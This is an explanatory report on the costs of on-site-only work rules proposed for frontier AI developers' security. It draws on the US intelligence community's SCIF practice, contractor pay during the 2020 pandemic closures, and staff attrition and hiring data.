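# On-site-only work in secure facilities: what it costs, and what it would cost AI developers

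## What an on-site-only rule is and why it is proposed for AI developers

An on-site-only rule requires staff to do certain work in an approved building, not at home or while traveling, whatever equipment they carry. US intelligence agencies have long worked this way, and two documents published in 2026 set out similar rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

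AI developers hold two assets that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage. Level 4 is meant to counter the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The benchmarks for levels 1 to 3 do not limit where staff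 work.

The limit begins at level 4, where staff may reach systems that hold insights only from a small set of approved, fixed office locations that meet conditions on physical security, connection and monitoring. A researcher could not log in from a conference or a hired desk, even if the company's encrypted connection would technically let her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this measure under remote work, but the approved locations are offices, so on a plain reading level 4 already excludes the researcher's home. Level 5 forbids remote work on any task that involves insights, or systems that can administer them, and requires that work to be done on secured company premises. Staff may not discuss protected insights outside approved areas, even in private. The company might require people to live on or next to the site, and it would restrict their travel, especially to places where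 a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them.

The other document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers weights as well as insights. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the top level in an earlier RAND framework for weights. The standard puts every point from which a person can reach the protected network inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to US intelligence standards for physical security. Areas with no network path to the protected information are "Black Zones", and one building may contain both.

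The standard allows several Red Zones in different cities, joined by encrypted links, and names San Francisco as a possible site for a remote office. An engineer would therefore not have to move near the data centre, but she would have to travel to a Red Zone.

Once inside, she could not be alone, because the standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. Only staff at the highest of five internal vetting levels may enter without an escort, so someone at the fourth level needs a fifth-level colleague beside them for the whole visit. Two-person integrity would rule out home working even without a rule about location, since the second person has to be in the room. Even in an approved building, a researcher who wants to look at a failed experiment at midnight needs a colleague willing to come in too.

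Both documents are proposals that describe what a given level of protection would need, not present practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive and take no position on which insights deserve which level; a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, with a note that a listing does not imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

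The task force wants companies to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Hardened facilities can take years to build and approve, so the rooms would have to exist already. Staff hired on flexible terms could lose those terms within the same six months, which makes the experience of firms that called remote workers back to the office relevant.

### Why secret work is tied to a room

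The model for a Red Zone is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), a room, vault or whole building approved for the most closely held US intelligence information. An official must inspect and accredit each one. In September 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued uniform construction standards so that a room approved by one intelligence agency counts as approved for the others. There are probably thousands of SCIFs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities*. Federal News Network reports that the vast majority of US intelligence agency employees work in them.

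Classified work requires an approved room as well as an approved worker. Someone the government has vetted and cleared to handle classified information may not take it home, because her home is not accredited. She also could not open it there, because the computers that hold it are on separate networks whose terminals are in the approved rooms. Locks, alarms and guards control entry to these rooms, and staff leave their phones and other personal devices outside.

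Hardly any private house would meet the building rules for an approved room, which Thiergart and colleagues summarize. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be shielded and must not open. Additional shielding stops radio signals from the equipment escaping, because a well-equipped listener can extract information from them. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if material lies open in the room, or within fifteen if staff lock it in approved containers. For Red Zones, the standard also requires entry vestibules with two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following an employee in.

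Unlike in the government's version, an AI developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the Red Zone under the draft standard. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. A company could thus accept all the burdens of working in a SCIF-like room and get a weaker guarantee.

### Why the idea appeals for AI

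The case for an on-site-only rule starts with what a thief would gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use such insights could learn from them how to build the next several models, whereas stolen weights provide only one. The *SL5 Standard* is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research and facing an adversary equivalent to a thousand skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

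Insights are also harder to protect than weights. Weights are very large files. RAND's earlier framework requires them to be kept on servers and off laptops from its second level upwards, and the *SL5 Standard* adds a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, so that copying a model out would take impractically long. Some of the most valuable insights fit in a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are also in code, internal documents, messages and people's heads, so protecting them affects much more of the working day.

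RAND's catalogue of 44 attack routes includes home working for at least two reasons. Researchers who use personal devices or work from home are in less controlled surroundings than a data centre, so attackers have more chances to exploit outdated software. Someone working from home also cannot check an odd email request by asking the colleague in person whether they sent it.

An on-site-only rule protects screens, documents and network connections reasonably well, but it doesn't protect what researchers remember after they leave the building. This is presumably why level 5 also covers living quarters, travel and private conversation. RAND's experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, so it is unclear how much theft an on-site-only rule would prevent.

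### Three rules that arrive together

Telework means working from home or another place outside the employer's site for some or all of the week. Hybrid work splits the week between office and home. On-site-only work allows no home days for the tasks it covers, but the same person could spend four days in a Red Zone and write a public blog post at home on the fifth, if the post contains nothing protected. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry association, holds in *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life* (2023) that intelligence agencies have already shown they can sustain a hybrid model. Which work a company treats as protected may affect the cost more than anything else in the rule.

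An on-site-only rule is also stricter, for the work it covers, than the return-to-office mandates that many technology firms have issued. Those mandates require staff to attend on a set number of days, but they normally allow an engineer to work at home after dinner or at her parents' house during a school holiday, which an on-site-only rule forbids.

Secure facilities usually combine the rule about place with two others, on what people may carry into the room and whether the network inside reaches the internet. RAND's security levels introduce the three rules separately. Level 3 bans personal devices for AI research but lets people work where they like. Level 4 introduces the approved offices, keeps outside devices out of secure research areas, removes Wi-Fi from the buildings concerned, and takes production systems that handle highly sensitive insights off the public internet. Level 5 completely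 isolates the most protected insights. The *SL5 Standard* imposes all three rules together in its Red Zones, which ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls and use a network with no outside connection.

A return-to-office mandate, by contrast, usually changes where people work but still lets them use their phones and the internet. This makes the two kinds of workplace hard to compare. When someone leaves a job in a SCIF, the reason may be the commute, the day without a phone, or the time it takes to look something up on a separate computer. Losing internet access is a separate burden that this report does not count.

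Much of the friction at the highest security levels comes from another measure, dividing secrets among isolated teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on that data. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media. An on-site-only rule does not cause this delay, because Dr. Chen would wait just as long if everyone already came to the office five days a week.

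### What the experts agreed on

RAND consulted twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They largely agreed on the basic measures of levels 1 and 2. RAND called measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture "highly controversial". Neither side generally disputed the need for strong security or the burden it would impose, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the burden for a particular organisation with particular secrets.

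Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as compartmented facilities and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against a hostile state.

The agreement that the costs are large deserves some weight because it includes people who favour the measures. But the experts gave no figure, and security specialists far outnumbered researchers among them: RAND's table of expertise lists four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and one in AI research. The people who would work under the rule every day had little say in judging how it would affect their work. Still, when RAND's team sorted the experts' remarks, its two examples of a measure demanding high effort or cost were the use of SCIFs and the elimination of remote work.

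*Moving to the Unclassified*, a RAND study by Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018), examines how intelligence agencies could do some of their work outside secure facilities. The advantages it lists include access to outside expertise, the ability to keep operating during a disruption, and easier recruiting and retention. An on-site-only rule gives up some of each of these advantages.

An on-site-only rule affects an AI developer in several ways. Work stops when people cannot reach the site, and at level 5 RAND allows no exceptions to the operational constraints, even when systems are down. Some staff leave, and some candidates never apply. Those who stay may want higher pay because they can no longer work from home. Inside the room, the ban on phones and the need for a second person slow ordinary tasks and make private life harder to manage. Working side by side may also make people more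 or less productive. Many AI researchers already spend much of the week in an office, so an estimate of the rule's cost should include only what the rule adds.

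## What happened to cleared contractors when secure sites closed in 2020

Of the drawbacks of on-site-only work, lost work when staff cannot reach the site has the clearest historical example. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made it dangerous to fill the shared rooms where US intelligence staff did most of their work. Few secure sites closed completely, but agencies sharply cut the number of people allowed inside, and much of the work could not be done from home.

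The disruption affected contractors most. These are employees of private companies who work for the government, often at desks in its buildings. At the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites, contractors made up 69% of respondents to a staff survey in the summer of 2020.

### How an empty seat became lost income

*Evaluation of the National Reconnaissance Office's COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020), which the NRO's Office of Inspector General carried out while the response was still under way, draws on a survey and on interviews with agency leaders, site commanders and a sample of contracting companies. On 16 March the NRO divided most of its workforce into a blue team and a gold team, which came in on alternate weeks. Health officials were advising people to stay about six feet apart, and halving the number present was the quickest way to do that in buildings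 designed for the full workforce.

The half who stayed at home could do little work, since most of the NRO's work requires its Top Secret network. Government employees could record the lost time as paid emergency leave. Contractors could not, because many of their companies sell labour by the hour and invoice only for hours worked. A company with staff at home therefore had to pay them from its own funds, make them use up their leave, or lay them off. Companies on fixed-price contracts could still collect the agreed price, but they might have to absorb the cost of the idle time.

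Cleared workers without pay might take other jobs, and companies could not replace them quickly because vetting is slow. Senator Mark Warner (2020), then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the White House budget office on 2 April that inconsistent treatment of contractors could lead to "a permanent loss of capability". He also warned that severe cutbacks might create counterintelligence risks. He did not explain these, but he presumably meant that foreign services can more easily recruit people who know secrets and have just lost their income. If so, requiring on-site work to protect secrets can also put them at some risk when a site closes.

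### Shifts, rotations and 80-hour weeks

Agencies and companies tried to get as much work as possible from the seats they had left. In mid-March, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, offered telework to everyone whose job allowed it. *Defense Intelligence Agency Retools During COVID-19*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, describes how managers separated tasks that needed a classified setting from those that did not, and kept the headquarters for the most important classified work. In a 6 April update, the Defense Intelligence Agency (2020) described teams of about a quarter of an office's staff that worked one week on and one week off. Others stayed in reserve to cover absences for illness, isolation and childcare. The agency exempted a few units, including its medical intelligence centre, which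 worked daily with everyone available.

Occupancy recovered slowly. In June the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, still had just 25% of its workforce on site, according to FCW's *A look at how the IC is getting back to work* (2020).

Shift work preserved more hours than weekly rotation did. The contractor Hexagon Federal ran three shifts a day in its SCIFs, its chief operating officer said in AFCEA's *Negotiating Secure Work During the Pandemic*. When a room can hold only a third of its usual staff, keeping it open around the clock still lets everyone work a full week, though some of them work at night. Federal News Network's *DoD, IC juggling telework, workforce flexibilities to accomplish classified work* describes flexible schedules and time-sharing as the general rule for intelligence staff who needed a SCIF.

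Working alternate weeks halves each person's hours unless they work double weeks, as some NRO contractors did. Many told the inspector general that their managers had encouraged or forced them to work 80 hours in their week on site, which let the company bill the same total as for two ordinary weeks. Some of those hours produced little. One contractor wrote, "We were at work but had nothing to do." Schedules for contractors and government staff did not always match, so a contractor could spend a week in the building with nobody to direct the work.

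Some of the idleness came from contract terms and missing equipment rather than from secrecy. In a March 2020 notice, the Defense Intelligence Agency (2020) suspended every contract clause that restricted telework on unclassified tasks, so it did not have to amend thousands of contracts one by one. Classified work away from the site still needed review. The NRO told its contractors that it would not change contracts to let them do unclassified work at home, so most could do none there. The NRO also lacked an unclassified network that staff could use outside its buildings. Better preparation would have reduced the idleness at the NRO without moving any classified information off site.

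The immediate damage to the NRO's output was small. The agency reported that it met all its data collection obligations throughout, and its director was more worried about capabilities due in a year's time. One would expect this when managers give scarce seats to urgent work. It is less reassuring for a research organisation, where most of the work is the kind the NRO postponed.

The survey probably understates how badly the closure affected people. The inspector general ran it in July and August on the agency's Top Secret network, so anyone who had been at home since March, or had already quit, could not answer.

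### Section 3610 and the "ready state"

Congress responded with the CARES Act, an emergency package that became law on 27 March 2020. Section 3610 let agencies reimburse contractors for paid leave they gave to employees or subcontractors who could not work at a government-approved site because of closures or other restrictions, and who could not do their jobs remotely. It covered an analyst whose files were on a classified network, for example, but not a colleague who could write unclassified software on a laptop.

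The payments were meant to keep contractors in a ready state, which the DoD Office of Inspector General defines as the ability to mobilise and resume work in a timely manner. Agencies could reimburse companies for leave averaging up to 40 hours a week per person, at the lowest billing rate that applied under the contract, minus any tax credits the company received for the same leave. The White House budget office at first prohibited agencies from including profit, but in July only advised against it.

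Congress provided no separate money to pay contractors who couldn't work while the sites were closed. An agency that wanted to pay them had to take the funds from elsewhere in its budget, and it could refuse. INSA and other associations asked Congress for dedicated funding because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were drawing on money meant for other uses.

In its *IC Guiding Principles for the IC Acquisition & Procurement Community* (April 2020), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) urged intelligence agencies to send as many contractors as possible home in a ready state. It promised to support agencies that let development deadlines slip to keep buildings emptier, and it had already cut its own procurement staff on site. Companies had to record idle hours separately so that auditors could check them later, and each agency had to add up what it spent. For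 costs incurred before 27 March, contractors could ask for an adjustment to the contract price instead. On 9 April, ODNI publicly called the CARES Act a powerful tool, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues statement on CARES Act*.

One sentence in the guidance limited payment to people who could not enter the government site their contract assigned them to, but many contractors work in secure rooms that their own company owns or rents. The White House budget office confirmed on 17 April that these rooms counted if the government had approved them.

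### What the agencies spent

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied Section 3610 twice. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (September 2020) compared guidance from the seven agencies that had each committed more than $10 billion to contracts in the 2019 fiscal year, and examined the public contract database up to 20 July 2020. Only three agencies had recorded any use of Section 3610, totaling about $22 million over 39 contract actions.

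That figure was misleading. The Department of Energy, whose contractors run the national laboratories and clean up nuclear waste, had reimbursed them nearly $550 million for leave taken by more than 9,000 people. Only $0.5 million of that appeared in the database, because the department had mostly used money already committed to existing contracts. The Pentagon's entries were too high, and officials could confirm only $18.3 million of the $108.8 million recorded under Section 3610.

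GAO heard several explanations for the low use elsewhere. Officials did not want to take money from modernisation and military readiness, and some agencies had other ways to compensate contractors. Industry groups also complained that the Pentagon's draft procedure required companies to assemble many documents before they knew whether any funds existed.

The second study, GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), covered the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and NASA from 31 January 2020 to 31 March 2021. The four agencies identified at least $882.8 million in paid leave costs. Their own counts still differed from those in the public database.

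| Agency | Agency's own count, $ million | Public database, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 760.7 | 357.9 |
| Department of Defense | 73.2 | 91.3 |
| NASA | at least 47.5 | 11.1 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The Department of Energy accounts for 86% of the total, and its figure covers costs contractors had claimed, subject to later audit. The Pentagon's share is small mostly because it decided not to find money for repayments. In December 2020 it told Congress that its contractors had incurred an estimated $4.25 billion in leave costs that might qualify, equal to 1.5% of its contract commitments over the same period. It later estimated $7 billion for the 18 months to September 2021. By March 2021 it had repaid less than 2% of the $4.25 billion.

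The Pentagon's estimates are rough. Its largest contractors supplied approximate figures, and officials extrapolated them to the whole defence industry. The companies submitted no formal claims or supporting documents, and they had an interest in a high number while Congress was considering whether to provide funds. Still, even half of $4.25 billion would be a lot to pay people who were unable to work.

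These sums are a poor measure of the cost of secrecy. They are too high for that purpose because workers who tested or built aircraft and ships and could not enter the plant qualified, as well as those who handled classified information. On the other hand, the government had designated the defence industry as critical infrastructure and expected its staff to keep working normal schedules, so many people in secure rooms never went on leave. Neither study covers the intelligence agencies, which are the closest match to an AI developer under an on-site-only rule but do not report to the public database. The NRO's inspector general evaluated that agency's use of Section 3610 separately in January 2021.

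### What contractors told the auditors

For the 2021 study, GAO also interviewed representatives of 15 contractors, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and a horticultural training centre. Twelve said repayment had a great or moderate effect on their ability to keep employees, particularly those with specialised skills or clearances. One said the money had eased its fear of permanently losing people with years of training and experience. Others mentioned morale and said staff had kept their health insurance as well as their pay.

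GAO warns that its sample cannot be generalised. It chose companies that had received or requested the money, and these companies have little reason to call it useless. The auditors collected opinions about keeping staff but did not compare departures with and without repayment. They asked less about hiring, though GAO had put the government's security clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because of delays. Those delays make it understandable that the companies worried about losing cleared people. The NRO continued hiring, and candidates who could not travel recorded video answers to the panel's questions.

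The contractors' accounts also suggest that the problem was limited. Eleven of the 15 had moved employees to other contracts or projects. Fourteen sought repayment on only some of their federal contracts, and one on just 1% of them. Another was claiming for three employees in January 2021, less than 1% of its workforce. An AI developer with nearly all its research inside the secure room would have less other work to give people than a large defence company has.

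NASA's contractors had an easier time because, even before the pandemic, their contracts contained clauses for periods when a site is inaccessible, such as after a hurricane. Several companies told GAO that NASA's process for repaying them was clearer than the Pentagon's. The Department of Homeland Security paid out little because it kept its facilities open and found other tasks for people. For example, when most staff worked from home and offices needed less routine cleaning, it changed its contracts so that cleaners did more thorough work.

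Auditors found few faults in how agencies applied the measure. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 37 contracts and reported in December 2020 that officials had generally followed the rules but had to rely on companies' own statements that nobody else was paying for the same leave. GAO recommended that the White House budget office collect lessons for the next emergency. The summary page of GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* lists that recommendation as open as of March 2024.

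### The cost of one idle worker

Suppose that a cleared engineer costs $75 an hour once benefits, payroll taxes and overheads are added to wages, an amount known as the loaded wage. The figure is an assumption chosen for illustration. Forty hours a week comes to about 173 hours a month:

173.3 hours × $75 = $13,000 per idle worker per month.

Keeping a team of 200 idle would cost $2.6 million a month. If the team worked alternate weeks at normal hours, it would lose half its time, at a cost of $6,500 per person a month. The cost rises in proportion to pay, so at $300 an hour an idle month costs $52,000 per person.

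As a rough check, the Department of Energy's figures of nearly $550 million for just over 9,000 people work out to about $61,000 each. If all of them were idle from the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March until the end of July, that is about $13,300 per person per month. GAO does not say how long each person was on leave, and shorter absences would make the monthly figure higher.

Wages only approximate the loss. Employers normally expect work to be worth more than they pay for it, so a month of idle time on an urgent project costs more than the payroll. The loss is smaller if staff catch up afterwards. The NRO's 80-hour weeks show that people can recover some lost hours, but doing so tires them and hurts morale.

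### A closure compared with an ordinary week

All of these figures come from a shock that made sites partly unusable. They don't include the everyday burdens of on-site work, such as commuting, the loss of flexible hours, and candidates who never apply. Those burdens already existed in 2019, when every building was open and nobody claimed money for them. A company could therefore go years without a closure and still find an on-site-only rule expensive.

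The 2020 figures also don't apply directly to an AI developer. Its researchers are mostly salaried, so the company would keep paying them while losing their work, whereas an hourly contractor might lose income in the first week. The lost work could also do more harm than in 2020 because of competition. The pandemic restricted all employers of cleared staff at the same time, but a fire or power failure at one company's only secure site would leave its rivals working normally and free to recruit.

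The rules proposed for the highest security levels would allow less flexibility than the agencies had. Two-person integrity would prevent a Red Zone from operating with one person in each room, the natural arrangement during an epidemic. The DIA could review requests to do classified work elsewhere, which RAND's level 5 would not allow.

The cost this adds to the rule depends on how often sites close. A company that loses half its protected working hours for six months loses a quarter of a year's protected work. If that happens once in twenty years, the average loss is 1.25% of payroll for that work, and if it happens every five years, it is 5%. Nobody has good data on how often closures happen, and the pandemic was an extreme case. A second accredited site in another city, which the *SL5 Standard* permits, would protect against a local flood or power failure if it had spare desks. It would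 have helped much less in March 2020, when the same distancing rules applied everywhere.

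## Staff departures, hiring and morale in intelligence and defense agencies

Vaccination let intelligence agencies start bringing staff back to their secure rooms in 2021, and most returned to roughly the job they had held in 2019. But many private companies and civilian federal agencies kept telework after the emergency, so someone who had never minded commuting to a SCIF could now compare it with similar work done partly or wholly from home. Agencies could therefore lose staff even if their own jobs had gotten no worse.

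Telework at other employers probably draws away support and technical staff faster than the mission staff who collect and analyse intelligence, because support and technical skills are easier to use elsewhere. An accountant, a contracting officer or a software engineer can do much the same work for thousands of other employers. An analyst who has spent fifteen years on one country's missiles, using material she can read only in a SCIF, has fewer other jobs to choose from, and most of those are in SCIFs too.

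### Officials who blamed telework

On 29 November 2022, John Kirchhofer, chief of staff of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that attrition was rising among human resources specialists and contracting officers, and that the agency needed to offer them some work from home (Federal News Network). He said these people "can go anywhere in the federal government", and that most agencies outside intelligence let them work from home full time (Defense One, 2022). Mission staff would stay in the SCIF.

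Remote work was hard to arrange even for support staff. The DIA kept its HR, finance and training systems on its classified network, so an HR specialist could not use them from home, even for tasks that were not sensitive. Kirchhofer wanted to move some of these systems to less restricted networks.

Karen Mumford, the DIA's head of contracting, told an industry conference that telework had caused retention problems. Her office allowed some telework but was losing officers to agencies that allowed it full time, according to GovCon Wire's *IC Agencies Pushing Telework Expansion to Address Workforce Attrition*. A pay gap is a less likely reason for these moves than for an engineer's move to a technology company, because federal agencies pay such staff on broadly similar scales.

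GAO's *Civilian Telework and Remote Work*, published in January 2026, contains the widest set of official opinions. GAO interviewed officials from 19 Department of Defense components, including one intelligence agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Officials from 10 to 13 of the components said they had lost people to organisations with more telework. One official said attrition rose, especially in hard-to-fill computing jobs, when staff began returning to their worksites. Officials from one to three components mentioned problems such as lower morale and retention among staff who couldn't telework because their work was classified or had to be done on site.

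GAO mostly chose components that used telework heavily, and it spoke to telework managers and personnel officials, who may have been inclined to defend the policy. But GAO counted only the losses that officials happened to bring up, so the real number of components with losses could be higher. The department had never formally evaluated how telework affected retention, and some officials said it was hard to separate telework from the other reasons people stay or leave.

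GAO's analysis of time sheets supports Kirchhofer's account of where the competition came from. The DIA had trouble keeping HR and contracting staff, the two groups for whom home working was most common elsewhere in defense. In three pay periods of 2024, these groups logged about a third of the department's fully remote hours, though they are just two of several hundred occupations. Contracting staff also logged more telework hours than any other occupation.

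### What the published attrition rates can tell

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, has released more figures than its sister agencies, mostly in officials' remarks. In 2015 its director could claim voluntary attrition below 2%, according to Defense One's *The NSA's Brain Drain Has a Silver Lining* (2023), an opinion piece by a former intelligence officer. In 2017 an NSA spokesman put attrition at a little under 6% of roughly 36,000 employees, after a steady rise since 2009, according to a Reuters report that The Star published as *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017). A jump from 2% to 6% in two years would not be a steady rise, so the 2015 figure probably leaves out retirements.

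Some specialists left the NSA at higher rates. In January 2018, agency officials put the departure rate at 5.6% for science, technology and mathematics staff, and at 8 or 9% for hackers and round-the-clock operations centre staff (The Virginia Gazette, 2018). According to accounts from the time, the causes were an unpopular reorganisation, friction with President Trump and competition from technology companies. These departures came before the pandemic made telework common, so much of the NSA's loss of technical talent has causes that home working would not remove.

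Fewer figures are available for the years after 2020. ClearanceJobs' *NSA Hiring Over a Thousand in the Next Year* (2024) reports that the NSA had lowered its attrition rate by "more than a percent", but doesn't give the earlier rate. If that means one percentage point, and the workforce is still about 36,000, about 360 fewer people left each year. AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command and NSA Positioned To Persevere Personnel Cuts* reports that the NSA's acting director, William Hartman, told Congress in a 2025 hearing that the agency loses about 7% of its workforce to retirement every year. That would be about 2,500 of 36,000 people, twice the 1,200 or so that the NSA has historically hired in a year, so either the rate is recent or Hartman was counting more than retirements.

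Attrition across the federal government was 1.5%, 1.3%, 1.5% and 1.8% in the four quarters of fiscal year 2021, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Who is quitting and retiring*. That adds up to 6.1%, close to the NSA's overall rate before the pandemic. Quits surged in the private economy that year, but the government had only a slight rise in the last quarter.

An overall attrition rate can also hide the most damaging departures. In Just Security's *CIA Is Losing Its Best and Brightest*, a former CIA officer recounts that the agency's chief operating officer pointed to its consistently low attrition, then conceded that the statistics do not show who is leaving. An AI developer would face the same problem, since losing five senior researchers could hurt it more than losing fifty other staff.

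The most useful comparison would be between the NGA, which offered more telework than most intelligence agencies during the pandemic, and the NSA, which was still considering hybrid work in 2023. If telework limits drive people out, the NSA's attrition should have risen relative to the NGA's after 2020, particularly among support staff. The agencies' public statements do not include the yearly attrition rates by occupation needed to check this.

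### What staff gave as their reasons

The DIA's own staff survey is the best available test of Kirchhofer's claim, because the agency asked people who planned to leave why they wanted to go. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2020 Workforce Engagement Survey*, 46% of those planning to leave within a year cited poor promotion prospects, 38% bureaucracy and 28% dissatisfaction with senior leaders. The agency published a separate breakdown for its human resources office, one of the groups Kirchhofer later worried about. There 21% of respondents planned to leave within a year, and those who did gave these reasons:

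| Reason for planning to leave (DIA human resources office) | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chances of promotion | 43% | 39% |
| Too little recognition for work | 32% | 39% |
| Lack of tools and resources to do the job | 19% | 36% |
| Bureaucracy and inefficient processes | 24% | 36% |
| Too few development opportunities | 24% | 28% |
| Poor work-life balance | 16% | 28% |
| Dissatisfaction with supervisor or management | 15% | 22% |
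| Inconvenient location or long commute | 19% | 22% |
| Too little access to flexible work arrangements | 18% | 19% |
| Too few chances to move sideways | 19% | 17% |

Lack of flexible arrangements ranked ninth and barely changed between the two years, even though the pandemic began between them. Lack of tools rose by 17 points, the largest increase. Part of that increase may reflect problems with telework, since HR staff sent home in 2020 could not reach systems on the classified network. Telework also affects work-life balance.

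These results are limited evidence about later years. The DIA ran the survey in 2020, two years before Kirchhofer spoke and before anyone knew which employers would make telework permanent. The agency reported that only 42% of staff responded, down 19 points from the year before. But staff at home could take part, because the agency let people answer on an unclassified network, and 57% of respondents did so.

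Morale at the DIA held up in the first pandemic year. All 13 of its staff survey index scores, which cover topics such as pay, teamwork and leadership, rose in 2020, and the share of staff planning to leave fell by one or three percentage points, depending on the release of the results. The crisis may have temporarily united staff, and people who had stopped caring may not have completed the survey.

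Surveys of cleared workers outside government come mainly from ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with security clearances. It makes money from hiring, so it benefits when employers believe that cleared workers are scarce and ready to change jobs. Government Executive's *National Security compensation set a record high in 2023* (2024) reports that 57% of respondents worked for employers that offered remote or hybrid options in 2023, up from 46% in 2022. Some employers may not have offered these options to all staff, so the share of respondents who could work from home was probably lower. Still, some cleared workers evidently do not spend every day in a SCIF.

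In the same survey, 79% said they were at least somewhat likely to change employers within a year, down four points from a year earlier, though "somewhat likely" is a loose test. Only 6% thought it very likely that they would leave the cleared industry within five years. When asked to pick up to three things that would make them happier at work, more than two-thirds chose pay, far more than chose remote work, which also ranked behind training and certifications, according to ClearanceJobs' *National Security Compensation Sets Record High According to New Report* (2024).

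### Hiring for rooms without telework

On-site jobs can also fail to attract qualified applicants. One defense component told GAO that it had advertised a hard-to-fill position and received 30 local applicants, all unqualified. After the component reclassified the job as remote, 1,000 people applied. Another used telework and remote work to fill critical computing jobs in places with few qualified people. Much of the gain in such cases comes from recruiting over a wider area, so hybrid work, which still requires regular attendance, would have helped these employers less than fully remote work did.

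Intelligence leaders expected similar gains. The Intelligence and National Security Foundation's *The Future of the IC Workforce* (2021) summarizes a three-part video series that the foundation, the charitable arm of the industry association INSA, ran that year with the contractor Avantus Federal and ClearanceJobs. All six speakers were optimistic about remote work, largely because it would help agencies recruit and keep staff. Candidates outside the Washington area had become easier to reach, so the CIA had widened its recruiting. Eliahu Niewood of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, suggested starting recruits on unclassified problems and getting them cleared over time.

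The paper records opinions from a panel whose organisers included a recruiting business, and it has no figures on hiring or departures. Its only evidence from staff is a survey at the State Department's intelligence bureau, where employees overwhelmingly supported remote work and wanted a hybrid option. The bureau's acting head, Kin Moy, still called working in the office "Plan A". The contract terms that had kept contractors from doing unclassified work at home in 2020 also made hiring harder, because a company could not offer a recruit two days at home even for unclassified work.

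ClearanceJobs' *The 2023 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2023) attributes companies' growing difficulty hiring enough cleared candidates to both inflation and the appeal of remote work in industry. Vacancies are also slow to fill because clearing a contractor takes three to five months, according to Mumford. But none of the officials or recruiters cited here says how many candidates refused a cleared job because it had no telework.

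The NSA and the DIA still managed to recruit. The NSA's hiring dipped in 2020 and 2021, then rose to about 3,000 people a year, one of the largest drives in its history. The timing helped, because from autumn 2022 the agency was contacting technology workers on LinkedIn while companies such as Meta and Amazon were laying off staff, according to The Washington Times (2023). By September 2024, the DIA had "more talent than we can possibly onboard", its career manager for analysts said in Defense One's *Intel agencies are awash in young talent. But can they keep it?* (2024). She was talking about analysts, who join for work they can't do anywhere else, whereas the DIA's complaints about telework had concerned HR and contracting.

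### The 2025 order to return to the office

On 20 January 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to return employees to in-person work full time, with limited exemptions. The Defense Department stopped routine telework four days later. It gave its most senior civilians a week to return, the next tier three weeks and everyone else up to four months. By the end of July, about 62,000 of its 780,000 civilian employees, or 8%, had not returned to full-time work in person. About 17,000 of them had accommodations, typically for a disability. The other 45,000 included military spouses, staff without a desk to return to, and people who had agreed to resign but were still on the payroll.

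Defense civilians had already worked 81% of their hours in person in 2024, which limited the effect of the return-to-office order. It did affect people in occupations that relied on telework, and about 20,000 employees had permission to work remotely from beyond commuting distance. In its plan for carrying out the order, the department warned of risks to recruitment and retention.

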